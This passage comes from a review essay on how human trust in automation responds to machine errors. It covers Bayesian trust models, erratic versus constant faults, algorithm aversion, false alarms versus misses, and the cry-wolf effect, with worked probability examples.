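In this model, however, trust depends only on the number of successes and failures, not on their order. An operator who saw five failures followed by 45 successes ends up with the same trust as one who saw the successes first. This fits badly with both the evidence that early experience has a lasting influence and the idea that recent events count for more. Ignoring order also makes the model slow to adjust when a machine gets better or worse after long use. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assumed constant reliability and that they need longer studies to test the model beyond a single session.

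### People whose trust moves differently

The model predicted some people's trust much better than others', so Guo and Yang used clustering to group the participants into three types, based on the size of the model's prediction errors and the participants' average trust. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" rises and falls roughly as the model predicts, then stabilizes. The trust of "oscillators" swings up and down in ways the model cannot predict. "Disbelievers" report very low trust whatever the machine does. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust.

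An average loss of four points per failure doesn't describe any of these types very well. A disbeliever's trust is already too low to fall much, while an oscillator's may fall by far more than four points and recover a few trials later.

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three types among 45 people on a different task. The participants directed a soldier through 100 houses in a simulated town. At each house, a drone advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending in the robot protected the soldier but took about ten seconds. Going in directly was faster, but the soldier lost health points if there was a threat inside. The drone's advice counted as a success if following it gave a better result, in time and health combined, than doing the opposite.

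Before the task, participants filled in questionnaires about their personality and attitudes to automation. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two types. They were also less extraverted than the oscillators, with weaker evidence that they were less agreeable. The oscillators were more frustrated after the task than the Bayesian decision makers, but this may be a result of their experience with the drone rather than a cause of their swings in trust.

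These links between traits and types are tentative. Bhat and colleagues compared the groups on several traits with only 45 people, so one or two differences could have arisen by chance. The link with low expectations is the most believable, but it is unsurprising, because low trust defines a disbeliever. It is also unclear how distinct the types are. Clustering divides people into groups even if they lie along a continuum, and the oscillators are partly the people whose trust the model fails to predict.

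Researchers have since built a decision tree that predicts a person's type from personal characteristics with 70 percent accuracy. Whether that is much better than guessing depends on how common each type is. If two-thirds of people were Bayesian decision makers, assigning everyone to that type would be right 67 percent of the time.

### Is it irrational to lose more than one gains?

A perfectly rational person would also lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success, provided they expect the machine to succeed most of the time. Suppose someone knows that an aid is either good, meaning right 90 percent of the time, or mediocre, meaning right 70 percent of the time, and considers both equally likely. They expect it to be right 80 percent of the time. They learn little from a correct answer, since both kinds of aid are usually correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the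 aid is good rises from 50 to 56 percent, and its expected reliability rises from 80 to 81.25 percent. A wrong answer is three times as likely from a mediocre aid as from a good one, so it lowers the probability that the aid is good to 25 percent and its expected reliability to 75 percent.

The failure lowers trust by 5 points and the success raises it by 1.25, without any bias. These numbers are close to those in the picture experiment, but partly by luck, because they depend on which two aids one imagines.

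The ratio of four to one follows from how often the person expects the aid to succeed. Someone who expects a success with probability $p$ should lose $p/(1-p)$ times as much trust after a failure as they gain after a success. Otherwise their estimate would tend to drift in a direction they could predict, and they should already have moved it there. At 80 percent the ratio is 4, and at 50 percent it is 1. The ratios of 2.6 and 3.1 in the picture experiment are consistent with rational people who expected the aid to be right 72 to 76 percent of the time, which is reasonable for aids that were right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time.

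This does not prove that the participants were rational. Rational participants with the 90 percent aid should have come to expect more of it, and so shown a bigger imbalance between losses and gains than those with the 70 percent aid. Yang and colleagues found no such difference, though with 75 people split between three aids, they could have missed a modest one. A trust rating is also not an estimate of reliability, so the calculation can only show that the imbalance is roughly the size one should expect.

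Testing whether people give failures extra weight requires accounting for how surprising each outcome is. Psychologists do this using the prediction error, which is the difference between what happened and what the person expected, and the learning rate, which is the share of that difference by which the person adjusts their expectation. If someone expects success 80 percent of the time, a failure produces a prediction error four times as large as a success does. If the person also gave failures extra weight, their learning rate would be higher for failures than for successes.

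Learning faster from bad outcomes than from good ones can be rational too. Gershman (2015), in *Do Learning Rates Adapt to the Distribution of Rewards?*, tested a theory that people should learn faster from bad outcomes when good ones are common, and faster from good outcomes when good ones are rare. In experiments on learning from rewards, people mostly learned faster from bad outcomes however common the good ones were. Gershman suggests that this may reflect risk aversion. The result counts against the idea that people give failures extra weight only because failures are rare.

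Other experiments show more flexible learning. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, Pulcu and Browning separately varied how volatile good and bad outcomes were, which changed how informative each was. People learned faster from whichever was more informative. These experiments also tested responses to rewards and punishments, not trust in machines.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found similar flexibility in how people learn about an AI. Their 200 participants watched a brief animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI picked as most numerous and how confident it was, and had to say whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time in every condition, but it was overconfident for some participants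 and underconfident for others.

Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to 50 judgements from each person. The model included baseline trust, the tendency to believe the AI regardless of its stated confidence. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers, so successes moved baseline trust more than failures did. In a third condition, where the AI's stated confidence was neither too high nor too low, the two rates were closer.

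A fixed bias against failures cannot explain this reversal. But the AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so people had no reason to expect it to succeed, as they would with ordinary automation. Baseline trust was also inferred from people's guesses, and nobody in the study rated how much they trusted the AI.

Besides rating their trust, the inspectors in the glass factory estimated how often each warning system had been right. Yu and colleagues report that the inspectors' estimates for the 70, 80 and 90 percent systems were fairly accurate by the end. If the inspectors had counted every failure two or three times, their estimates would have been much too low. So if failures do carry extra weight in trust, miscounting is probably not the reason. People may mind a machine's errors more than they value its successes, which is reasonable when an error does more harm than a success does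 good.

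## Why do some errors cost more trust than others?

A small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust in a machine more than a large, constant error does. Lee and See base this conclusion on the results of experiments by Muir and Moray (1996) and by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000). How much an error reduces trust also depends on how easy the task looks to the person watching and how well that person expected the machine to perform.

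### Constant and erratic faults

Suppose an operator at the milk plant wants a flow of 20 litres per second from a pump that always delivers 10 percent too much. Once she notices the pattern, she can request 18.2 litres per second and get the flow she wants. If the flow varies randomly around the target, she cannot compensate because the next error could go either way. Lee and See note that trust can grow even during a systematic fault if operators find a way to control the plant despite it. Riley found in 1994 that people also rely on faulty automation when they already know about the fault.

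A constant fault also stops being surprising. The first time the pump delivers 22 litres instead of 20, the operator gets 2 litres more than she expected, but after a few runs she expects 22. An erratic pump keeps producing small surprises however long she uses it. If trust falls whenever a machine does something unexpected, the erratic pump can eventually lose more trust than the consistently inaccurate one. The Beta model cannot represent this because it records only whether each trial went well or badly.

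Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment offers some indirect support. Operators separately rated their trust in how well the system performed and in the process by which it worked. The plant's performance mainly affected the first rating, and the presence of a fault mainly affected the second. A fault apparently made operators doubt how the system worked as well as what it produced.

Jieun Lee's milk plant, where both the pump and its display could have a constant or a random error, provides a check on the claim about erratic faults. The constant error was 10 percent, and the pump's random error had a standard deviation of 2 percent of the target. If those random errors follow a normal distribution, they average about 1.6 percent, roughly a sixth of the constant error. Jieun Lee nevertheless expected them to reduce trust more, because operators could not anticipate them. Averaging her results over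 the different versions of the plant gives these ratings of overall trust:

| Condition | Male students | Engineering students |
|---|---|---|
| Pump accurate | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| Pump always 10% too high | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| Pump randomly wrong | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| Display accurate | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| Display always 10% too high | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Display randomly wrong | 74.9 | 74.7 |

The display ratings follow the expected order, and the random error reduced trust about twice as much as the constant one. Operators trusted the randomly wrong pump as much as the accurate one, however, and gave their lowest ratings to the pump with the constant error. With nine operators in one group and ten in the other, only the difference between an accurate and a randomly wrong display was statistically reliable. The replications therefore do not establish that a random error reduces trust more than a constant one,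 even for the display.

The pump's random error may have been too small to notice. But the operators, who were engineering students, also failed to correct for the constant error, which is supposed to make such an error harmless. They scored 83.6 on average with the constant error, compared with 89.6 when the pump was accurate and 89.2 when it was randomly wrong. If they had worked out the correction, their scores should have held up. Operators who left the pump in automatic mode could not have applied the correction anyway, because the system chooses the target in that mode. A constant fault should damage trust less only if people recognise the pattern and can allow for it.

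The evidence on how trust changes over time is also inconclusive. In Muir and Moray's experiments, trust tended to grow with experience when the pump was accurate or constantly wrong, but not when it was erratic. Among Jieun Lee's male students, trust in the erratic pump grew slightly, from 76.9 after the first run to 80.4 after the fourth. A Bayesian test gave strong evidence that the change in trust did not differ between the pumps.

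Even when a fault is predictable, people sometimes have no chance to compensate for it. Jieun Lee's driving experiment compared system limitations with malfunctions. A limitation is part of the design, such as difficulty detecting lane markings in bad weather, and drivers can learn about it in advance. A malfunction is a mechanical or software error that they cannot foresee. Lee concluded that drivers reacted more to whether a dangerous failure occurred than to its type, although she had expected malfunctions to do more lasting damage. Her finding makes sense if drivers must suddenly take the wheel in both cases.

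### Failing at something easy

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested whether people lose more trust in an automated aid when it fails at a task they find easy. Participants used the aid to look for targets. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for one group and only on difficult trials for the other. In the second, it made errors either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials, and the errors on easy trials were either misses or false alarms.

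In both experiments, people whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and performed worse overall. In the first experiment, the aid that missed easy targets did not miss any difficult ones, so people rejected its advice on the trials where it could have helped them most.

They seem to have reasoned that an aid that misses an obvious target must be bad at finding hidden ones. This is a sensible inference about people. A student who cannot add is unlikely to be good at calculus, so a mistake in addition is stronger evidence that a student is weak at mathematics than a mistake in calculus is.

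An invented example shows how much more an easy error can reveal. Suppose a user thinks that an aid is equally likely to be good or poor, with these chances of missing a target:

| | Misses easy targets | Misses difficult targets |
|---|---|---|
| Good aid | 2% | 20% |
| Poor aid | 20% | 50% |

Before seeing the aid at work, the user expects it to find 65 percent of difficult targets. If it misses a difficult target, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the aid is good from 50 to 29 percent, and the user now expects it to find 59 percent of difficult targets. If it misses an easy one instead, the probability that it is good falls to 9 percent, and the user expects it to find only 53 percent of difficult targets. An easy miss therefore lowers the user's expectations about twice as much as a difficult miss, even for difficult targets.

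The calculation assumes that an aid that is bad at easy targets is also bad at difficult ones. But the targets that are difficult for a machine may not be the ones that are difficult for a person. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain and were told that their aid scanned each picture for contrasts suggesting a human being. Such a program could miss a soldier whose outline is obvious to a person but whose colours match the background. It could also pick out a patch of contrast too small for a person to notice. Someone who judges the aid by its failure on the first kind of picture will underestimate it on the second.

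People may also react to easy errors because these are the only errors they can see. If nobody tells users the right answer, they can be sure the aid is wrong only when they know the answer themselves. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites the 2006 experiments as evidence that people's dependence on an aid varies with how obvious its errors are. Suppose two aids each miss 20 targets out of 200, but one misses only plainly visible targets and the other misses only nearly invisible ones. The first aid's user sees 20 mistakes, while the second aid's user sees hardly any. The first user would trust the aid less, even without inferring that an aid that misses easy targets will also miss difficult ones.

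Under both explanations, errors should reduce trust more when users know the task well. In 1997, Kantowitz and colleagues found that a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues also provides weak support, since wrong advice reduced trust slightly more when the person's own first answer had been right.

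Users may therefore keep trusting an aid more than they should if it fails only on cases they cannot judge. Improving the aid on difficult cases will barely increase their trust, but a few mistakes on easy cases can make them reject good advice.

### Expecting machines to be nearly perfect

In one of the experiments with the camouflaged soldier, Dzindolet and colleagues told half of the participants that they would see decisions made by an automated aid, and the other half that they would see those of a previous participant. They told both groups that the aid was not perfect. On average, the first group predicted that the machine would make 14 errors on 200 pictures, and the second group predicted that the person would make 46.

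In 2002 Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that such high expectations can lead to disuse once people discover the machine is imperfect. Madhavan and Wiegmann developed the idea in a 2007 review comparing trust in people with trust in automation. Researchers use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that automation performs almost perfectly. According to the hypothesis, people lose more trust after a machine's mistake than after a person's because they did not expect the machine to make one.

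If trust equals the success rate people predicted, one failure falls 93 points short of expectations for the machine and 77 points short for the person. If people then adjust their trust by the same share of the gap in both cases, the machine's failure would reduce trust only 1.2 times as much as the person's. The difference is larger for successes, which exceed expectations by 7 points for the machine and 23 for the person, so trust in the person would rise about three times as much after the same correct answer.

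Now suppose both turn out to be right 80 percent of the time. As people learn this, trust in the machine will fall by 13 points and trust in the person will rise by 3, so both will end at 80. High expectations can therefore explain why trust in the machine falls further, but not why it would end up below trust in an equally good person. For that, people would have to hold the machine's errors against it in some other way.

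Differences in expectations may also help explain why researchers disagree about how unreliable automation must be before trust collapses. Lee and See report that trust seems to fall steeply below a certain level of reliability, but estimates of that level range from 60 to 90 percent. They conclude that no single figure applies to every system, because trust also depends on when failures happen, what they lead to and what people expected.

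People can lose trust in a machine that makes no mistakes. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied automation that can take over decisions from the operator when time is short. Trust fell when the automation made errors, but it also fell when people disagreed with a correct decision. Operators may not be able to tell the two apart at the time. When the automation carried out safety actions without letting people intervene, trust held steady if it was completely reliable but tended to fall if it was highly but not completely reliable.

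Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan tested the hypothesis directly in 2000 by comparing reactions to the same errors from a machine and from a person. In a simulated pasteurisation plant, participants could hand control of the pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. According to Lee and See, trust developed similarly in both groups and dropped quickly when the pump's performance declined. That counts against a large difference between reactions to machines and to people, at least for a continuous control task.

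The best-known result from the soldier experiments also provides weaker support than it appears to. Participants judged about 200 pictures, each shown for three-quarters of a second, and saw the aid's decision only after giving their own. They then chose whether to be rewarded for their own decisions or the aid's on ten randomly selected pictures, with each correct decision worth 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Among participants who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent still chose their own decisions.

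Distrust was only one of their reasons. In one of the experiments, 23 percent of participants said they chose as they did because they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt obliged to earn their own reward, and one wrote that a reward based on their own performance seemed more "fair". This reason was more common among those paired with a human aid (44 percent) than among those paired with a machine (17 percent), so people can be reluctant to depend on human aids too. In a 1993 study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

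Dzindolet and colleagues also found that people relied on the aid more when they received feedback on its superior performance after every picture, at the end of the task, or both. Seeing a machine make mistakes therefore does not seem enough to put people off, since feedback after every picture reveals all of the aid's errors, including those that people would otherwise miss. This feedback also showed people their own errors, which were more numerous. Without it, they may have noticed the aid's failures on easy pictures and remained unaware of many of their own on difficult ones.

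### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on forecasting appears to show the opposite. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid a statistical model after seeing it make errors, and named this "algorithm aversion". Their five studies used forecasting problems such as predicting how well applicants to a business school would do. Some participants first saw how the model performed, some saw how a human forecaster did, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. In some of the studies, the participant was the human forecaster.

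People who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Seeing the human's errors reduced confidence in the human much less. *Reproducing the original findings*, a page of statistical code, recalculates the percentage of people who chose the model in each condition and gets the published figure. This confirms the arithmetic, but because it uses the original data, it can't show whether other people would behave the same way.

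The simple expectation hypothesis, that trust falls from unrealistic expectations to an accurate estimate, cannot fully explain this finding, because participants had evidence that the model was better and still preferred the human. They also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they believed that, they could reasonably expect the model to keep making errors and a person to correct theirs. The belief did not help them here, because the human forecasts remained worse.

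A model's failure can thus damage trust more because people expect the model to repeat it. This seems to conflict with the finding that a constant fault damages trust less than an erratic one, but both can be true if the damage depends on whether the user can compensate for the fault. An operator who knows that a pump delivers 10 percent too much can request less. Someone who must accept or reject a whole series of forecasts cannot correct each one, so a persistent flaw is a reason to choose another forecaster.

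Logg, Minson and Moore published contrary evidence in 2019 and called the effect "algorithm appreciation". Their participants made numerical estimates and forecasts, including forecasts of the popularity of songs, and then received advice. They gave more weight to the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. Researchers whom the team asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

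Logg and colleagues' participants took advice without first watching the algorithm fail, whereas algorithm aversion appeared most clearly after people had seen the model's errors. People can favour an algorithm at first and turn against it later, which fits the high expectations that Dzindolet and colleagues recorded before participants had used the automated aid.

How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Algorithm appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between an algorithm and another adviser. It was also weaker among professionals who regularly made forecasts, and they were less accurate because they gave the advice too little weight. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own judgement, which would also explain much of the self-reliance in the soldier experiments.

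A 2025 meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues covered 163 studies of whether people prefer AI or humans for various kinds of decision. People tended to favour AI when they considered it more capable than humans and saw no need for the decision to consider individual circumstances. When either condition was missing, they tended to favour humans. This helps explain why studies of different tasks disagree. However, a person who prefers an AI for a given task can still lose more trust in it than in a human after an error.

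The evidence that people penalize machine errors more than human errors is therefore mixed. It is strongest when people choose between forecasters after seeing them perform, and weak or absent when they supervise a controller they believe is either a machine or a person.

### How far distrust spreads

An error in one part of a system can reduce trust in other parts that work well. In Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. Lee and Moray likewise found in 1992 that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

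Lee and See call this property "functional specificity". Trust is highly specific if a person trusts each part of a system according to what that part can do, and unspecific if one level of trust covers the whole system. An operator with highly specific trust can run a faulty pump by hand and leave the heater on automatic. An operator with unspecific trust may take over both, which doubles the manual work and gives up automatic control of a heater that was working well.

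Ratings by Jieun Lee's engineering students show how distrust can spread within a single component. The students rated their trust in the pump's control of the flow separately from their trust in its display. Trust in the control averaged 81 when the display was accurate, 79 when it always read 10 percent too high and 69 when it was randomly wrong. Random display errors therefore lowered trust in the control by about 12 points. Faults in the pump had a less certain effect on trust in the display, which averaged 71 when the pump was accurate and 64 when it delivered 10 percent too much. A Bayesian test favoured no effect by about 3 to 1. The male students' separate ratings showed no reliable effect in either direction.

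Some of this spread is reasonable. An operator who cannot trust the display has no easy way to check the pump, so she has less reason to be confident that it is delivering the right amount. A faulty pump gives her less reason to doubt the display, since an inaccurate pump can have an accurate gauge. Operators may also be unable to tell which function is at fault. If a reading of 22 litres could mean a bad pump or a bad gauge, an operator has some reason to suspect both. Nine of the twelve male students noticed that something was wrong but could not say how errors in the display differed from errors in the pump.

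Operators can judge an independent controller by its own output. If the pump fails while the heater keeps the milk at the right temperature, they have no reason to distrust the heater unless the two share a hidden cause of failure, such as faulty software from the same supplier. Operators in the early experiments had little reason to suspect a shared cause.

Distrust spreads further in some other tasks. In a simulated flight task that Keller and Rice reported in 2009, people kept a cursor on a moving target while watching several gauges. Automated aids helped them monitor the gauges, and some aids were less reliable than others. Keller and Rice tested whether people trust each aid separately or trust the system as a whole. System-wide trust fitted the results better, because people behaved toward a perfectly reliable aid much as they did toward an unreliable one beside it.

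The difference from the milk plant may depend on how much attention people can spare. Trusting each aid separately requires remembering which one was wrong and how often, which is hard while steering. Another possible reason is that the flight aids did the same kind of job, whereas a pump and a heater do visibly different ones. Lee and See expected the specificity of trust to depend on operators' goals and the information they receive. On that view, a designer can limit the spread of distrust by showing clearly which part has failed, but only if operators have time to look.

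## Do false alarms and missed events damage trust in the same way?

A warning system can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong, which is a false alarm, or by staying silent when something is, which is a miss. The Beta model treats both as failures, but false alarms give the operator reason to doubt the system's alarms, while misses give reason to doubt its silence. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner has little reason to run outside when it sounds. But if it also detects every fire, the owner can still rely on its silence.

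### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions. The first, compliance, is acting when the system gives a warning. The second is staying passive while the system is silent. Meyer called this "reliance", but that word also covers letting any machine do a task, so "relying on silence" is clearer.

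Meyer developed the distinction three years later in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, which analyses how people ought to respond to warnings. As Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, explain, a rational operator would base each behaviour on a different probability. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. Relying on silence should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of silent occasions on which nothing is wrong:

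$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{true alarms} + \text{false alarms}}, \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{\text{correct silences}}{\text{correct silences} + \text{misses}}$$

False alarms appear only in the first formula and misses only in the second. The formulas therefore predict that false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance on silence.

Operators who doubt a system's alarms answer them slowly or not at all. If they instead doubt that the system will alert them to every problem, they keep checking the instruments themselves, which leaves less attention for the rest of their work.

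### When false alarms damage both

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested the prediction in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while they watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the needle left its permitted range and the student had to press a key as quickly as possible.

The first group worked without an aid, and the second had a perfect aid that spoke a warning whenever the needle went out of range. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60 percent of trials, and the students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

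False alarms reduced compliance, as predicted. After a true alarm, students took 1.69 seconds to respond with the false-alarm-prone aid, versus 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid. Students without any aid took 0.91 seconds on the corresponding trials. The false-alarm group probably checked the gauge before answering, but they still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Misses did not reduce compliance, as students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alarms in 0.37 seconds.

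To measure how much students relied on the aid's silence, Dixon and colleagues recorded how far the ball strayed before any alarm or failure in each trial, when a student who trusted the silence could ignore the gauge. The average tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone aid, 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the two imperfect aids could be due to chance, but false alarms clearly worsened tracking compared with the perfect aid. This contradicts the prediction, because the false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its silence was completely dependable.

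Dixon and colleagues suggest several explanations. The frequent alerts may themselves have been distracting. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so students may have concluded that the aid was bad in general. Or they may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the alarm, in which case the extra looking was preparation rather than distrust of the aid's silence. This last explanation seems especially plausible because the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Someone who expects an alarm within seconds, and expects to have to check it, has good reason to read a difficult gauge in advance.

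Rice found in 2009 that false alarms and misses can each reduce both compliance with an aid's alarms and reliance on its silence. Participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with aids that were between 55 and 100 percent reliable. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance. Rice and McCarley reported in 2011 that false alarms had less effect on reliance when the aid did not present them as explicit messages, which supports the idea that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more.

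Other experiments fit Meyer's prediction better. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports a flight simulation in which 88 people used signalling systems that were 60 or 90 percent reliable and prone either to false alarms or to misses. The false-alarm rate affected people's compliance with alarms but not their reliance on the system when it was silent.

Manzey and colleagues also found no sign that false alarms made people doubt an aid when it gave no alarm. Their students inspected containers of a chemical product with an aid that showed a red light for a suspected defect and a green light otherwise. In the groups where only 10, 30 or 50 percent of the red lights were correct, every student accepted nearly all the green ones. When another set of students could check the containers, those with the most false alarms checked the green lights least often. Their green lights were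 also the most accurate, at 98 percent, so they were responding to that accuracy and not to the aid's poor record with red lights.

Misses may damage trust more than one would expect from their number. In the same experiment, students checked green lights significantly more often when 93 percent of those lights were correct than when 98 percent were.

The effects on whether operators respond to alarms and whether they rely on silence are therefore at least partly separate, and how much false alarms damage both depends on the task. But most of this evidence is about behaviour rather than trust itself. An operator who responds slowly to an alarm may distrust it, or may just have learned that it is worth checking before acting.

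### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

If the event it is meant to detect is rare, even an accurate detector will be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose that 1 percent of cases are dangerous, and that a detector catches 95 percent of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. In 10,000 cases it produces these results:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
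| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alarms, 495 are false, which is 84 percent. The silence, on the other hand, is wrong only once in about 1,900 cases. The general formula for the share of true alarms is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the base rate, meaning the share of cases that are dangerous, $h$ is the share of dangerous cases that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of safe cases that it wrongly flags. If 20 percent of cases were dangerous, the same detector's alarms would be true 83 percent of the time.

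A designer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more events. In the standard model of signal detection, the evidence for danger follows one bell curve for safe cases and another, centered higher, for dangerous cases, and the detector sounds when the evidence passes a threshold. To make half of this detector's alarms true, the designer would have to raise the threshold until it caught only about 81 of the 100 dangerous cases. False alarms would fall from 495 to about 81, but misses would rise from 5 to about 19.

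Designers often accept many false alarms because missing a real event can be disastrous. But after repeated false alarms, many operators start to respond slowly or stop responding. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

### How people answer unreliable alarms

For the dissertation *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), Bliss had 138 students work on other tasks while alarms sounded. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The others answered all the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarms and the difficulty of the other tasks modestly affected how often students responded. Bliss and two co-authors published the matching result as *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying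 Reliability* (1995).

Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a quarter of the alarms are true and a person answers a quarter of them at random. That person will be right about $0.25^2 + 0.75^2$, or 62.5 percent, of the alarms. Ignoring every alarm would give 75 percent correct decisions. Whether ignoring them is wise depends on the stakes. If $M$ is the cost of ignoring a real event and $F$ is the cost of responding to a false alarm, responding is worthwhile when

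$$\text{PPV} > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If ignoring a real event is as harmful as responding to a false alarm, the operator should respond to alarms that are true more than half the time. If ignoring a real event is 20 times as harmful, the operator should respond even to alarms that are true only 5 percent of the time. By that standard, the operator should respond to every alarm from the detector in the example above, although 84 percent of them are false. Operators may know exactly how often the detector is wrong and still make a serious mistake by ignoring it.

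Manzey and colleagues found less matching than Bliss did. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students decided whether to rework each container or let it pass, while also doing sums to order chemicals. They could not check the containers. The aid always caught 80 percent of defective containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 10 to 90 percent by changing how common defects were. Students gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one.

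On average, response rates rose with the share of true alarms, from about 16 percent when a tenth were true to nearly 100 percent when most were. But individual students used different strategies. Of the 35 students in the groups where half of the alarms or fewer were true, sixteen ignored almost every alarm, three answered almost every one, and sixteen answered some and ignored others. Students who answered only some usually answered a larger share of the alarms than the share that were true. When half of the alarms were true, for example, they answered 66 percent.

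The difference from Bliss's result may come from what the students knew. Manzey and colleagues gave their students 100 practice trials with feedback and then told them exactly how often the aid was right. Ignoring the alarms was also sensible when fewer than half of them were true, because it earned the most points possible on the alarm task and left more time for ordering chemicals.

### Letting people check

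The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check whether an alarm was true. In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that showed the container's true condition. Each check took about eight seconds, and they could not order chemicals during that time. Even when only a tenth of the alarms were true, most students checked nearly all of them, and nobody ignored 90 percent or more.

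As a result, students made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They responded correctly to 98 percent of alarms when a tenth were true, but to 87 percent when nine-tenths were true, because they accepted many of the more reliable alarms without checking. A student would have been wrong a tenth of the time, and lost the same number of points, by ignoring every alarm in the first group or obeying every alarm in the second. Students apparently tolerated a small risk of reworking a good container but not of letting a bad one pass.

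Checking alarms reduced the number of orders students completed. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, students averaged about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds, but still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. Adding another task did affect the result, so being able to check may help less when operators are already busy.

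False alarms can be almost irrelevant when alarms are very easy to check. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students collect minerals with a simulated drill. A tone signalled that a cart in a hidden window might be full. The four versions of the aid detected 67 to 91 percent of full carts and sounded for 3 to 15 percent of carts that weren't full. Students responded to about 97 percent of the tones whichever version they had.

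The rewards explain why. Drilling earned three minerals a second, while dealing with a full cart earned 100. A two-second look would forfeit six minerals, so it would be worthwhile even if only one tone in ten were true. The finding does not show that people are indifferent to false alarms when responding means giving up much more.

### Alarm fatigue

People who work among frequent alarms can become slow to respond or stop noticing them, a problem known in hospitals and elsewhere as alarm fatigue. It is hard to avoid because emergencies are rare, so a device that monitors for one all day has many more chances to give a false alarm than a correct one. Manzey and colleagues cite analyses that trace a significant number of accidents and incidents in aviation and process control to inappropriate responses to alarms.

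In United States air traffic control, false alerts delayed the wider use of a potentially helpful tool. The Conflict Probe predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, reports that controllers generally thought the tool gave an unacceptable number of false or nuisance alerts. At the time, the warnings appeared only on a secondary display, which a controller working alone in heavy traffic might hardly look at. The agency wanted to add them to the main radar display but worried that they would distract controllers.

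False alarms can also change how the public responds. In the town of Carnation, where a warning siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that another alarm would still give her a rush of panic. But she would no longer act on the siren alone, and would wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real.

Familiarity with a job may also reduce compliance. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) tested people in a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision warning. Those who had operated agricultural vehicles were less likely to depend on its alarms than those who had not, perhaps because they felt more able to spot obstacles themselves.

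### Is an aid below 70 percent reliability worse than none?

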